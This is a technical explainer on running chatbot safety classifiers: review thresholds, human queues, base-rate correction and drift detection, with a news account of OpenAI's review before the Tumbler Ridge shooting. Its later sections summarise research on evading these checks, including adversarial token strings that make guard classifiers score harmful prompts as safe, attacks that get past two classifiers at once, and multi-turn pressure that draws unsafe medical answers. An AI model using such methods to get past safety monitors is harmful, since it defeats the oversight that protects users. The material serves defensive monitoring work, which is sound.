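When unread exchanges are allowed through, ranking by probability times severity prevents the most loss by a wide margin. It finds 95 fewer harmful exchanges than reading those most likely to be harmful, but five of the exchanges it finds account for more than half of the loss it prevents.

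A classifier that follows the cost rule would block all four groups, so a reviewer can help only by releasing benign users. The clear group has just 20 of them. In the borderline group, 94% of the blocked exchanges are benign, so almost every review corrects a mistake. The decision to block is least certain near the cut-off of 0.048, which would be 0.5 only if blocking a benign exchange were as bad as allowing a harmful one. Hu found that it helps to send people the least confident verdicts, but the test set was half harmful and both errors were weighted equally.

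As calculated earlier, a reviewer who misses 10% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 5% of benign ones does worse than an automatic block on the riskiest exchanges, those scoring above threshold B. In the weapons group, this reviewer would release one harmful exchange every two days. The average loss would be 1,000 a day, twice the loss from leaving the whole group blocked.

The riskiest exchanges should stay blocked while people read them. Reviewers can still use these exchanges to decide whether to warn a user, suspend an account or call the police, without undoing the block. The operator should also keep part of the daily quota for a random sample of unflagged exchanges, since none of the four queues shows what the classifier missed.

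### Learning when to send an item to a person

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple linear model to estimate the chance that a language model's moderation verdict is correct. The language model answers each question about a post with one of four digits, for yes, no, too little evidence, or a policy that doesn't cover the case. The last two count as inconclusive. The linear model uses the probabilities of the digits, the confidence the language model states in words and any inconclusive answer. If the estimated chance is too low, the post goes to a person. Posts with too little evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and those that the policy doesn't cover can go to someone who can change it.

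They built their text test of about 900 items so that the language model got 150 wrong, then compared the learned selector with simpler rules. For gpt-4o-mini, the rule that was cheapest to run looked only at the gap between the two most likely digits. It escalated 331 items to people, including 117 of the 150 errors, according to the published F1 scores. The learned selector escalated less than half as many items, 148, and caught nearly as many errors, 105.

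The reported costs fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for never asking a person. But the printed cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it adds no cost for the avoided miss and then also subtracts the cost of a miss from the cost of the review. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of a miss. The costs below count each error once and use the cost of a miss as the unit.

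| | Errors missed | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 33 | 331 | 245 |
| Learned selector | 45 | 148 | 140 |

The learned selector still clearly beats the simple rule, but it saves only 7% compared with having no review, rather than 70%. That figure assumes the reviewer corrects every error, and overlooking a tenth of them would eliminate the saving. At this review cost, escalating a case is worthwhile only if the language model is at least 64% likely to be wrong. The model was wrong in 71% of the cases the learned selector escalated, which is only slightly above that threshold. Where a review costs one hundredth as much as a miss, as in the running example, both methods should escalate far more cases.

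A second test used short videos in 12 languages, and the results varied by model. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the learned selector cut escalations from 90 to 20, which Bachar and colleagues count as a 22% saving. Judging by the published F1 scores, it caught only eight of the 45 errors, while the simple rule caught 30. An operator should therefore consider errors caught as well as cost before adopting a selector. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the language model to reason first inflated its confidence and harmed calibration, which agrees with Chegini and colleagues' results on guard models.

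### What happens in the queue

All these methods assume that human reviewers are always right or have a fixed error rate. Their error rate may instead depend on the queue, and an operator can test for this.

Showing reviewers the classifier's score risks anchoring, where their judgement shifts towards the number they see. A reviewer who sees 0.95 may look for reasons to agree. The review then adds little, and if the operator uses the verdicts to check calibration, the classifier will appear better than it is. The operator can test for anchoring by hiding the score from a random half of the reviewers. If those who see it call 70% of a batch harmful and those who don't call 50% harmful, the display is influencing verdicts. The system can still use the score to order the queue without showing it.

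When harmful exchanges are rare, checking a reviewer's agreement with a second reader would hardly expose careless work. A reviewer who approved all 500 exchanges in the weapons group without reading them would be right on 495. The operator can mix in exchanges that it already knows to be harmful and measure how many the reviewers catch. Adding 20 a day for 20 working days would give 400, enough to measure a catch rate of 90% to within three percentage points. Comparing catch rates early and late in a shift would show whether reviewers tire.

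Backlog grows suddenly rather than gradually. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and reading times vary at random, the average time to a verdict is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When a team can handle 1,000 exchanges a day and 900 arrive, each takes about 14 minutes on average from arrival to completion. When 990 arrive, the average rises to 2.4 hours. If 1,050 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 50 a day, and after 20 days each new exchange waits a day.

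*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) presents an algorithm that accounts for this delay when deciding which posts to escalate. According to the paper, platforms typically use fixed thresholds, and earlier theory assumed that human verdicts arrive immediately, with a fixed penalty for each review. The algorithm balances three losses: wrong decisions on unreviewed posts, delay from a congested queue, and mistakes from learning only from reviewed posts. A chatbot operator can apply the main idea without the full algorithm by raising the review threshold as the queue lengthens, which requires a continuous score.

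### OpenAI's review of an account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

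The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI's standard for referring a case to the police is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees read the messages. Some thought the police should know, others doubted that the case met the standard, and the company's leaders decided not to contact the police.

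The decision is now disputed in court. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia has also sued, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

According to OpenAI, the routing worked, in that the classifier flagged the conversations and people read them. But the reviewers had no answer to their second question. A score for violent content estimates how likely a conversation is to break a rule, not how likely its author is to attack someone, and the right cut-off for calling the police differs from the one for a ban. Suppose that failing to report a future killer is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless user, and that the police could prevent one such attack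 in ten. By the cost rule, a referral is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 1%, which is lower than the words "credible and imminent" suggest. The cut-off rises if needless police visits are judged to be worse than this assumes, since they can harm people in distress.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which side of such a line this account was on, because the company has not published how many users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. The ban also achieved less than it seemed to. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the shooter's name.

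## When the share of harmful traffic changes

The figures for thresholds A and B so far assume that 0.1% of exchanges are harmful. That share can change quickly. It may jump when a company lets people use its chatbot without an account, or drop when the company bans a few users who sent most of the harmful requests. If harmful and benign exchanges each look the same as before, the change is a base-rate shift, and the operator can correct the scores with one multiplication. Finding the new base rate is harder, and so is telling a base-rate shift from changes that the multiplication can't correct.

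### The same threshold at three base rates

A change in the base rate doesn't affect recall or the false positive rate, but it changes precision a great deal. The table shows a million exchanges at three base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful exchanges flagged at A | Benign exchanges flagged at A | Precision at A | Precision at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 50.0% |
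| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 9.1% |

A fall in precision is hard to detect from the number of flags. When the base rate drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, the daily total at threshold A falls only from 10,790 to 10,079, because nearly all the flags were already false. A reviewer checking individual flags would notice the fall in precision long before someone who monitors only the totals.

The right action can also change. In the band between A and B, 24% of traffic is harmful at the highest of these base rates, 3% at the middle one and 0.3% at the lowest. With the costs used earlier and a reviewer who makes no mistakes, the operator should send this band to human review at the highest and middle rates and allow it at the lowest. An operator without reviewers should block the band at the highest rate and allow it at the other two.

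An intrusion detector's precision also changes from day to day with the number of intrusions. The best detector in Axelsson's example had a precision of 67% with two intrusions a day. On a day with one intrusion, its precision would be 50%, and on a day with none, every alarm would be false.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an exchange x is harmful are the product of two ratios:

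odds = π / (1 − π) × P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)

The first ratio is the prior odds, which depend only on the base rate π. The second compares how often harmful and benign traffic produce an exchange like this one, and in a base-rate shift it stays the same. Write π₁ for the old base rate and π₂ for the new one. Dividing the new odds by the old ones cancels the second ratio and leaves

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

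Suppose a score was calibrated on data that was half harmful, so the old prior odds were 1. A score of 0.90 then means odds of 9. If only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the new prior odds are 1/999, so the same score means odds of 9/999, or about a 0.9% probability of harm. The table gives the result for other scores.

| Score on half-harmful data | Chance of harm at a 1% base rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
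|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

The correction adds the same number to the logit of every score. If the share of harmful traffic falls from 50% to 0.1%, the correction subtracts 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999. This is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, so an operator who already uses Platt scaling needs to change only the offset.

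The operator can also leave the scores alone and move the cut-offs. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false block, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 4.8%. For scores calibrated on data that is half harmful, this puts the cut-off at 0.83 when 1% of traffic is harmful, 0.98 when 0.1% is, and 0.998 when 0.01% is.

The correction only works if the score was calibrated for the old mix, and it is very sensitive to errors near the top of the scale. If a classifier gives a score of 0.999 to a group of exchanges, and 99% of them are harmful in the half-harmful data, the error is less than one percentage point. At a base rate of 0.1%, the corrected score is 50%, but only 9% of the exchanges with that score are harmful. Sending them to a perfect reviewer might still be the best choice, but an operator who trusted the corrected score would expect more than five times as many harmful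 exchanges as there are. A calibration test on a balanced benchmark can hardly distinguish 0.99 from 0.999 with a few hundred items in the top bin. It is safer to check the corrected scores on labelled exchanges from the deployment.

### Ranking within one stream and across several

Like temperature scaling, the correction ranks exchanges within a single stream in the same order as before, so it doesn't change which 1,000 exchanges a team reads. The ROC area and recall at a fixed FPR also stay the same when the base rate shifts.

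Sorting by raw score no longer ranks exchanges by their chance of being harmful when an operator merges streams with different base rates into one queue. Suppose the scores in both streams are probabilities that assume half of all traffic is harmful. An exchange scored 0.90 in a stream where 1% of traffic is harmful has an 8.3% chance of being harmful. One scored 0.95 in a stream where 0.01% is harmful has a 0.2% chance. Sorting by raw score puts the 0.95 exchange ahead, although the 0.90 exchange is more than 40 times as likely to be harmful. The operator should correct each stream's scores with its own base rate before merging them.

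Kinds of harm differ in the same way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the share of items that pass or fail. They propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

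They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The last column here shows the result of applying their formula to a million queries.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
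| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last two values differ from those Yu and colleagues printed, which don't follow from the formula. They give the equivalent of 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which reverses the order of the two categories. Their main point holds with either set of values, because the expected counts differ by a factor of several hundred even though every refusal rate exceeds 80%.

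These counts are rough because they assume that real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's, and because the formula leaves out severity, which Yu and colleagues treat separately. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. To account for severity, an operator can multiply each count by C_miss for its category, and a category with 11 expected failures may then rank above one with 9,000.

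### What a filter does to the next classifier

A cascade changes the base rate by design. In the example from the previous section, the first stage passes on 950 harmful and 99,900 benign exchanges, so the second stage receives traffic that is 0.9% harmful instead of 0.1%. Multiplying the second stage's odds by 9.5 to reflect this would usually be wrong.

Suppose that the second stage's FPR is 0.05% on unfiltered traffic. After filtering, it flags 760 harmful exchanges and about 500 benign ones, a precision of 60%, which is about the same as without the filter. The first stage also flags the benign exchanges that the second stage would flag, so the filter mostly removes exchanges that the second stage would have passed anyway. If the filter had changed only the base rate, the second stage would flag only about 50 benign exchanges, and its precision would be 94%.

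*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) distinguishes two assumptions that help explain this. Under label shift, or base-rate shift, the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same as before. A patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic, although the disease still causes the same cough. Similarly, a request to find vulnerabilities in code is more likely to be malicious in a stream with many attackers. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but a given input is as likely as before to belong to each class. A filter that selects exchanges by their text is closer to covariate shift, since passing through it doesn't make a particular text more likely to be harmful.

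If the second stage's score already used all the information the filter responded to, it would need no correction. If the filter used information that the second stage lacks, the odds should rise, but by less than the full factor of 9.5 when the two stages tend to make the same mistakes. The operator can find the right correction by labelling a sample of forwarded exchanges and calibrating the second stage on them.

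### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Nobody tells the operator what the new base rate is. But the share of exchanges that the classifier flags, q, is the sum of its correct and false flags:

q = πR + (1 − π)F

where R is recall and F the FPR. Solving for π gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

At threshold A on an ordinary day, q is 1.079%, so the estimate is (0.01079 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which matches the actual harmful share. If q rose to 1.79%, the estimate would be 1%.

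This calculation needs no new labels, but when harm is rare, a small error in the FPR causes a large error in the result. If the true FPR is 1.1% and the operator believes it is 1.0%, the classifier flags 1.179% of the traffic and the estimated base rate is 0.23%, more than double the true one. If the true FPR is 0.9% and the operator still assumes 1.0%, the estimate is negative. Axelsson identified the false alarm rate as the limit on a detector's usefulness, and it limits this estimate too. To get within 10% of the true base rate at threshold A, the operator would have to know the FPR to within 0.008 percentage points, which takes about six million labelled benign exchanges.

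A stricter threshold makes the estimate much sturdier. At threshold B, the same relative mistake, believing the FPR is 0.050% when it is 0.055%, raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But the best remedy is to have people read some of the flags. If they find that a share P of flagged exchanges is harmful, then

π = q × P / R

and the FPR drops out. Reading 400 of the exchanges above B gives P to within five percentage points, and therefore the base rate to within about 10% if recall is right. The operator is usually much less sure of recall. However, a constant error in recall makes every month's estimate too high or too low by the same factor, so the ratio between two months, which is what the correction needs, is almost unaffected.

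### Two published methods

The flag-rate formula is the two-class version of an older procedure. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) calls it the confusion matrix method and compares it with a new method that uses the scores themselves. The new method relies on the fact that correctly calibrated scores average to the base rate. It starts from the old base rate, averages the scores on the new data, takes that average as the new estimate of the base rate, corrects all the scores for it, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general way to fit models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing.

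For example, a classifier whose scores assume that half of all traffic is harmful might give 180 of 1,000 exchanges a score of 0.9 and the other 820 a score of 0.1. The average is 0.244, so the first estimate of the base rate is 24.4%. Correcting the scores for that base rate changes them to about 0.74 and 0.03. Their average across all exchanges is 0.162, so the second estimate is 16.2%. Correcting the original scores for each new estimate gives 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, and the estimates eventually settle at 10%. The corrected scores are then 0.5 and about 0.01, so the method has estimated the base rate and corrected the scores at the same time.

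Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up between 10% and 90%, and repeated this ten times. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. When it was 90%, they estimated 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods' estimates were too close to the 50% share in the training data. Correcting the outputs with EM's estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% when the true share was 10%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%.

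They also proposed testing whether the base rate has changed by comparing how well the old and new base rates explain the new data. The test detected the change in all ten repetitions at every altered share, and gave no false alarms when the share was still 50%. But the smallest share in this experiment was 10%, a hundred times the running example's base rate of 0.1%. An error of 4.7 percentage points would make an estimate worthless at that base rate, though it hardly matters at 10%.

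Lipton and colleagues returned to the confusion matrix method, which needs only the verdicts and works even with a badly calibrated classifier. The method also works for more than two classes, as long as the table of error rates has an inverse. For two classes, this means that recall and FPR must differ. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true shares as the data grow, and that the possible error is larger for classifiers that separate the classes poorly.

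They recommend a labelled set with equal numbers of every class if the operator doesn't know how common each class will be. An operator who knows that harm is rare should include a larger share of benign exchanges, because a small error in the false positive rate then matters far more than a small error in recall.

Comparing the distribution of the classifier's outputs on old and new data can reveal a shift. Under label shift, that distribution stays the same only if each class keeps the same share of the data. In experiments that removed some of the images of one handwritten digit, this test was more sensitive than a standard test on the images themselves, and it improved as the classifier improved.

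### Telling a base-rate shift from other changes

All these estimates assume that harmful and benign exchanges each look as they did before. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking this by reweighting the old data to the estimated new shares and comparing the result with the new data. If the two differ by more than would be expected by chance, something other than the shares has changed.

An operator with two thresholds can do a rough version of this check by estimating the base rate from each. Here are four days of data from the chatbot in the running example.

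| Day | Flags at A | Flags at B | Base rate estimated from A | Base rate estimated from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 10,790 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Twice as many harmful exchanges | 11,580 | 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| New benign topics, which raise the FPR at A to 1.1% | 11,789 | 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| Twice as many harmful exchanges, with the extra ones all scoring below A | 10,780 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

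The second and third days look alike at threshold A but differ in the number of flags at threshold B. On the second day, the operator should apply the correction. On the third, benign exchanges have started to score higher, perhaps because of a popular crime series, so doubling the odds for every exchange would only add more false alarms.

On the fourth day, a new jailbreak has doubled the harmful traffic, and neither estimate has changed. The problem is worse if attackers replace their old wording instead of adding to it. If recall at A falls from 80% to 40%, the flag rate falls too, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.05%, half the true one. An operator who applied the correction automatically would then halve the estimated odds that each exchange is harmful, and even more attacks would get through. Jailbreaks also damage a guard model's calibration, according to the audit by Liu and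 colleagues, so the score that goes into the formula is already unreliable.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how hard such attacks can be to detect. An algorithm added strings of tokens to harmful prompts until DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, scored them as safe. In a test with 22 of these prompts, a monitor that watched DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with another classifier's may still reveal the attack. In a separate set of 49 prompts that got past DeBERTa, its score differed enough from Llama Guard 3's to trigger an alarm on 37. Random strings of the same length triggered the alarm on only six of 49, so gibberish alone doesn't explain the result. But an attacker who can optimise against both classifiers at once does better. In a test with two versions of a larger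 DeBERTa, such an attack got past both on six of the 13 prompts that both had first scored as unsafe.

A policy change also breaks the correction. If an operator decides to forbid gambling advice, the share of exchanges that reviewers call harmful may double, even though users write the same things as before. The correction would raise the odds of harm for every exchange, including those unrelated to gambling. The operator needs new labels under the new policy, and possibly a new classifier. If the new policy only moves the line between milder and more serious cases of the same harm, a severity score like FlexGuard's may need only a new threshold.

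Scores can also change because the classifier has stopped working properly. Leong tested reasoning models as monitors with limits on their output tokens. At 16 tokens, three models from OpenAI and Google gave no valid score on any of 100 prompts because they used up the tokens on hidden reasoning. If the software turns an empty answer into a default score, this looks like a sudden change in traffic. OpenAI's o3 gave valid scores for half of the benign prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed 117 to do so for half of the harmful prompts with attack strings. A limit between the two would lose scores more often for attacks than for benign prompts. The attack prompts were also longer, so it isn't clear that they needed more tokens because they were harmful.

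### Detecting a shift without labels

Leong's main experiment tested whether a monitor can detect a change from the scores alone. The monitor compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or KS, statistic) is too big. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks from public collections or prompts with attack strings. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 repetitions gave 800 runs.

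The reported detection rate is 86.8%. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but 106 runs counted as failures because it also raised one before the shift began or on a matching stream with no shift, so the rate mostly measures false alarms. With the smaller window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma, while attack strings took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A monitor therefore needs its own settings for each classifier.

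These shifts were very large, from all benign to mostly harmful. The wording also changed along with the share of harmful traffic, so we can learn little from the results about a change in the base rate alone. In one condition, harmful passages were placed inside long harmless texts, but the test software cut every text at 1,000 characters. Two thirds of those examples contained nothing harmful after the cut. The monitor still raised an alarm, because it detects only that the scores look different.

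Smaller shifts were harder to detect. When a constant share of the stream was harmful, the KS monitor detected 80% of the shifts only once that share reached 20%. In a simulation, two methods that accumulate small deviations over time (CUSUM and EWMA) detected a share of 4%, after more than 900 prompts. Even 4% is forty times the base rate in the running example. But an operator with a million exchanges a day doesn't need such short windows. If the base rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the daily flags at threshold A would rise from 10,790 to 17,900, while chance alone would move them by about 200.

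Leong's false alarm rates were between 2% and 9.5% per 500 benign prompts. At a million exchanges a day, even the lowest rate would mean about 40 false alarms daily. On a more varied mixture of benign sources, including creative writing, code and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false alarm rate with DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting its threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM gave false alarms in every stream in one run on the mixture and in 6.6% of streams in another. Leong did not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM is robust.

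Leong also tested whether a system could adapt after an alarm without new labels. The classifier gives a set of possible labels for each item ("safe", "unsafe" or both), and conformal prediction sets a cut-off so that the set contains the right label 90% of the time. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic. This had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers, because the model that compared old and new items separated them perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers before the comparison raised the share of sets containing the right label on the public jailbreaks from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma.

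That is a large improvement, but the test doesn't match the method's assumptions. The old examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the texts. Leong calls the procedure a heuristic without a guarantee and didn't measure how often the system answered "both". That rate matters because a system that always gave both labels would always include the right one without separating harmful texts from benign ones.

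### Alarms that lead to an audit

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use alarms to decide when to collect new labels. They train two probes on a guard model's internal state, one to estimate how likely a "safe" verdict is to be wrong and the other to do the same for an "unsafe" verdict. If the estimate is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. Separate probes are needed because a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by missing harmful content, and an "unsafe" verdict only by flagging harmless content. The separate probes did better than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

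Across three guard models and two datasets, the system reversed between 29% and 81% of the "safe" verdicts that a language model applying the written policy labeled wrong. The highest figure was for a guard model called Beaver, but the share of safe items it blocked also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. That share fell in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Sandoval and Topcu fitted the probabilities behind these reversals on test data where unsafe items are common. An operator whose traffic is rarely harmful would first have to correct these probabilities for the base rate, or the system would reverse far too many "safe" verdicts.

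The detection test used simulated attacks on Llama Guard 3. Each attack consisted of items from one category of harm that the probes had not seen in training, and its share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor counted verdicts that looked likely to be wrong. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 items from that category had arrived. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 streams with no attack. A KS monitor on the ordinary scores also detected all 100 attacks, at a share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean streams. For detection alone, the simpler KS monitor looks at least as good.

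After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items, updates the probes and checks them on another 300 items. The update passes if recall and the share of safe items blocked are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the attack. If it fails, the operator labels more items, for up to four rounds, and retrains the guard model itself if no update passes. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, an update passed within this limit, usually in the first round, and the median number of labels used was 600.

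"Repaired" overstates what happened in some of the 79 episodes. Recall on unseen items improved in only 44 of them, and the median change was 1.4 points. The standard error of recall in each check was between three and seven points, so an update that had no effect could pass. In many episodes, the audit probably just confirmed that the system was still good enough, which is useful to know. More labels helped only a little, as 87 episodes passed when Sandoval and Topcu used all the data they had. They retrained the guard model for one of the remaining 13, which raised its recall by about six points but also made it block too many safe items in four of five attempts. Refitting the probes afterwards brought it back within the limits in all five.

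They also ran several attacks in a row and, after each repair, made the new mixture the monitor's reference. In two of five such sequences, a later attack raised no alarm because the reference already contained so many attacks. An operator who updates the reference should therefore also keep the original and compare new traffic with both.

### Drift within a conversation

Traffic can also change within a single chat. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) simulated people who keep pressing a medical chatbot after it refuses. It turned 466 risky medical questions into conversations of four user messages, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and choosing its tactics as it went. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers to 35% of the opening questions and 79% of the fourth messages.

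GPT-4.1-mini then classified each message as one of five kinds of medical risk or as benign. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% on the first message to 48.5% on the fourth, but it labeled only 1% to 7% of the risky messages benign at any stage. In almost all the new errors, it put a message in the wrong risk category. Two thirds of these messages were labeled "unlicensed practice", perhaps because the later messages increasingly resembled requests for a prescription.

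The classifier barely got worse for a system that only needs to know whether a message is risky. Sheoran and Hao used it to add a warning to each message it flagged, which reduced the share of unsafe answers to the fourth message from 79% to 27%. But the loss of accuracy would be serious for an operator who looks up C_miss by category or sends each category to a different team.

This part of the study also didn't test benign conversations, so the low miss rate can't be compared with an FPR. On single messages, the same classifier flagged 45 of 100 harmless XSTest prompts written to sound dangerous. A classifier whose risk scores rise as any chat goes on would have a low miss rate in an all-harmful test, but it would also flag more and more worried patients. An operator should therefore treat later messages as a separate stream, with their own base rate, FPR and calibration.

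### A maintenance routine

The operator should log the raw score of every exchange before any correction, either as a logit or with enough decimal places, because a score of 0.999 that has been rounded to 1.00 can't be corrected later. Each entry should also include the versions of the classifier, its prompt and the policy, the traffic stream, the position in the conversation and the action taken. The operator should log empty or malformed outputs as failures, never as a default score. Running a second classifier on a random sample and recording how often the two disagree also helps.

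People then need to read some exchanges every week. About 400 from above threshold B are enough to track the base rate, and a few hundred from between A and B show whether the current treatment of that band is still appropriate. A week's random sample from below A will contain almost no harmful exchanges, so the operator has to pool samples over months. New attacks are easier to find among exchanges on which the two classifiers disagree, but these can't replace the random sample, because both classifiers miss some attacks. The operator should also rescore a fixed set of labelled exchanges after every software change, since any shift in those scores comes from the classifier and not the traffic.

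| What the operator sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates from A and B rise or fall together, and reviewers confirm them | Base-rate shift | Change the offset |
| More flags at A but not at B, and reviewers find the extra ones benign | New benign content | Refit the calibration on recent labels |
| Steady flag rates, but more harm in the samples from below A | New attacks | Collect examples and retrain |
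| New scores on the fixed set | A changed classifier or prompt | Measure recall and FPR again and reset the thresholds |
| Reviewers give old exchanges new labels | A changed policy, or inconsistent reviewers | Relabel, then choose new thresholds or retrain |

In the running example, an operator without reviewers should start to block the band between A and B once the base rate passes about 0.16%. With perfect reviewers, reading that band stops being worthwhile when the base rate falls below about 0.03%. Between those values, the best action for the band as a whole stays the same, so the operator can leave the thresholds alone unless the queue grows too long.

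Recalibration is enough as long as the classifier still ranks harmful exchanges above benign ones. To check this, the operator measures recall at the FPR it can tolerate, using recent labelled exchanges from every band, weighted as in the earlier audits. If recall has dropped by more than the margin of error, no offset or new curve will restore it, and the classifier needs retraining. The new training data should include exchanges that the old classifier did not flag, because those contain the harmful ones it missed. Before release, the operator should test the new classifier on old attacks as well as new ones, and on enough benign traffic to measure the FPR at threshold B. Measuring an FPR of 0.05% takes several hundred thousand exchanges, so in practice the operator runs the new classifier alongside the old one for a day without acting on its scores, and has people read what it would have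 flagged.
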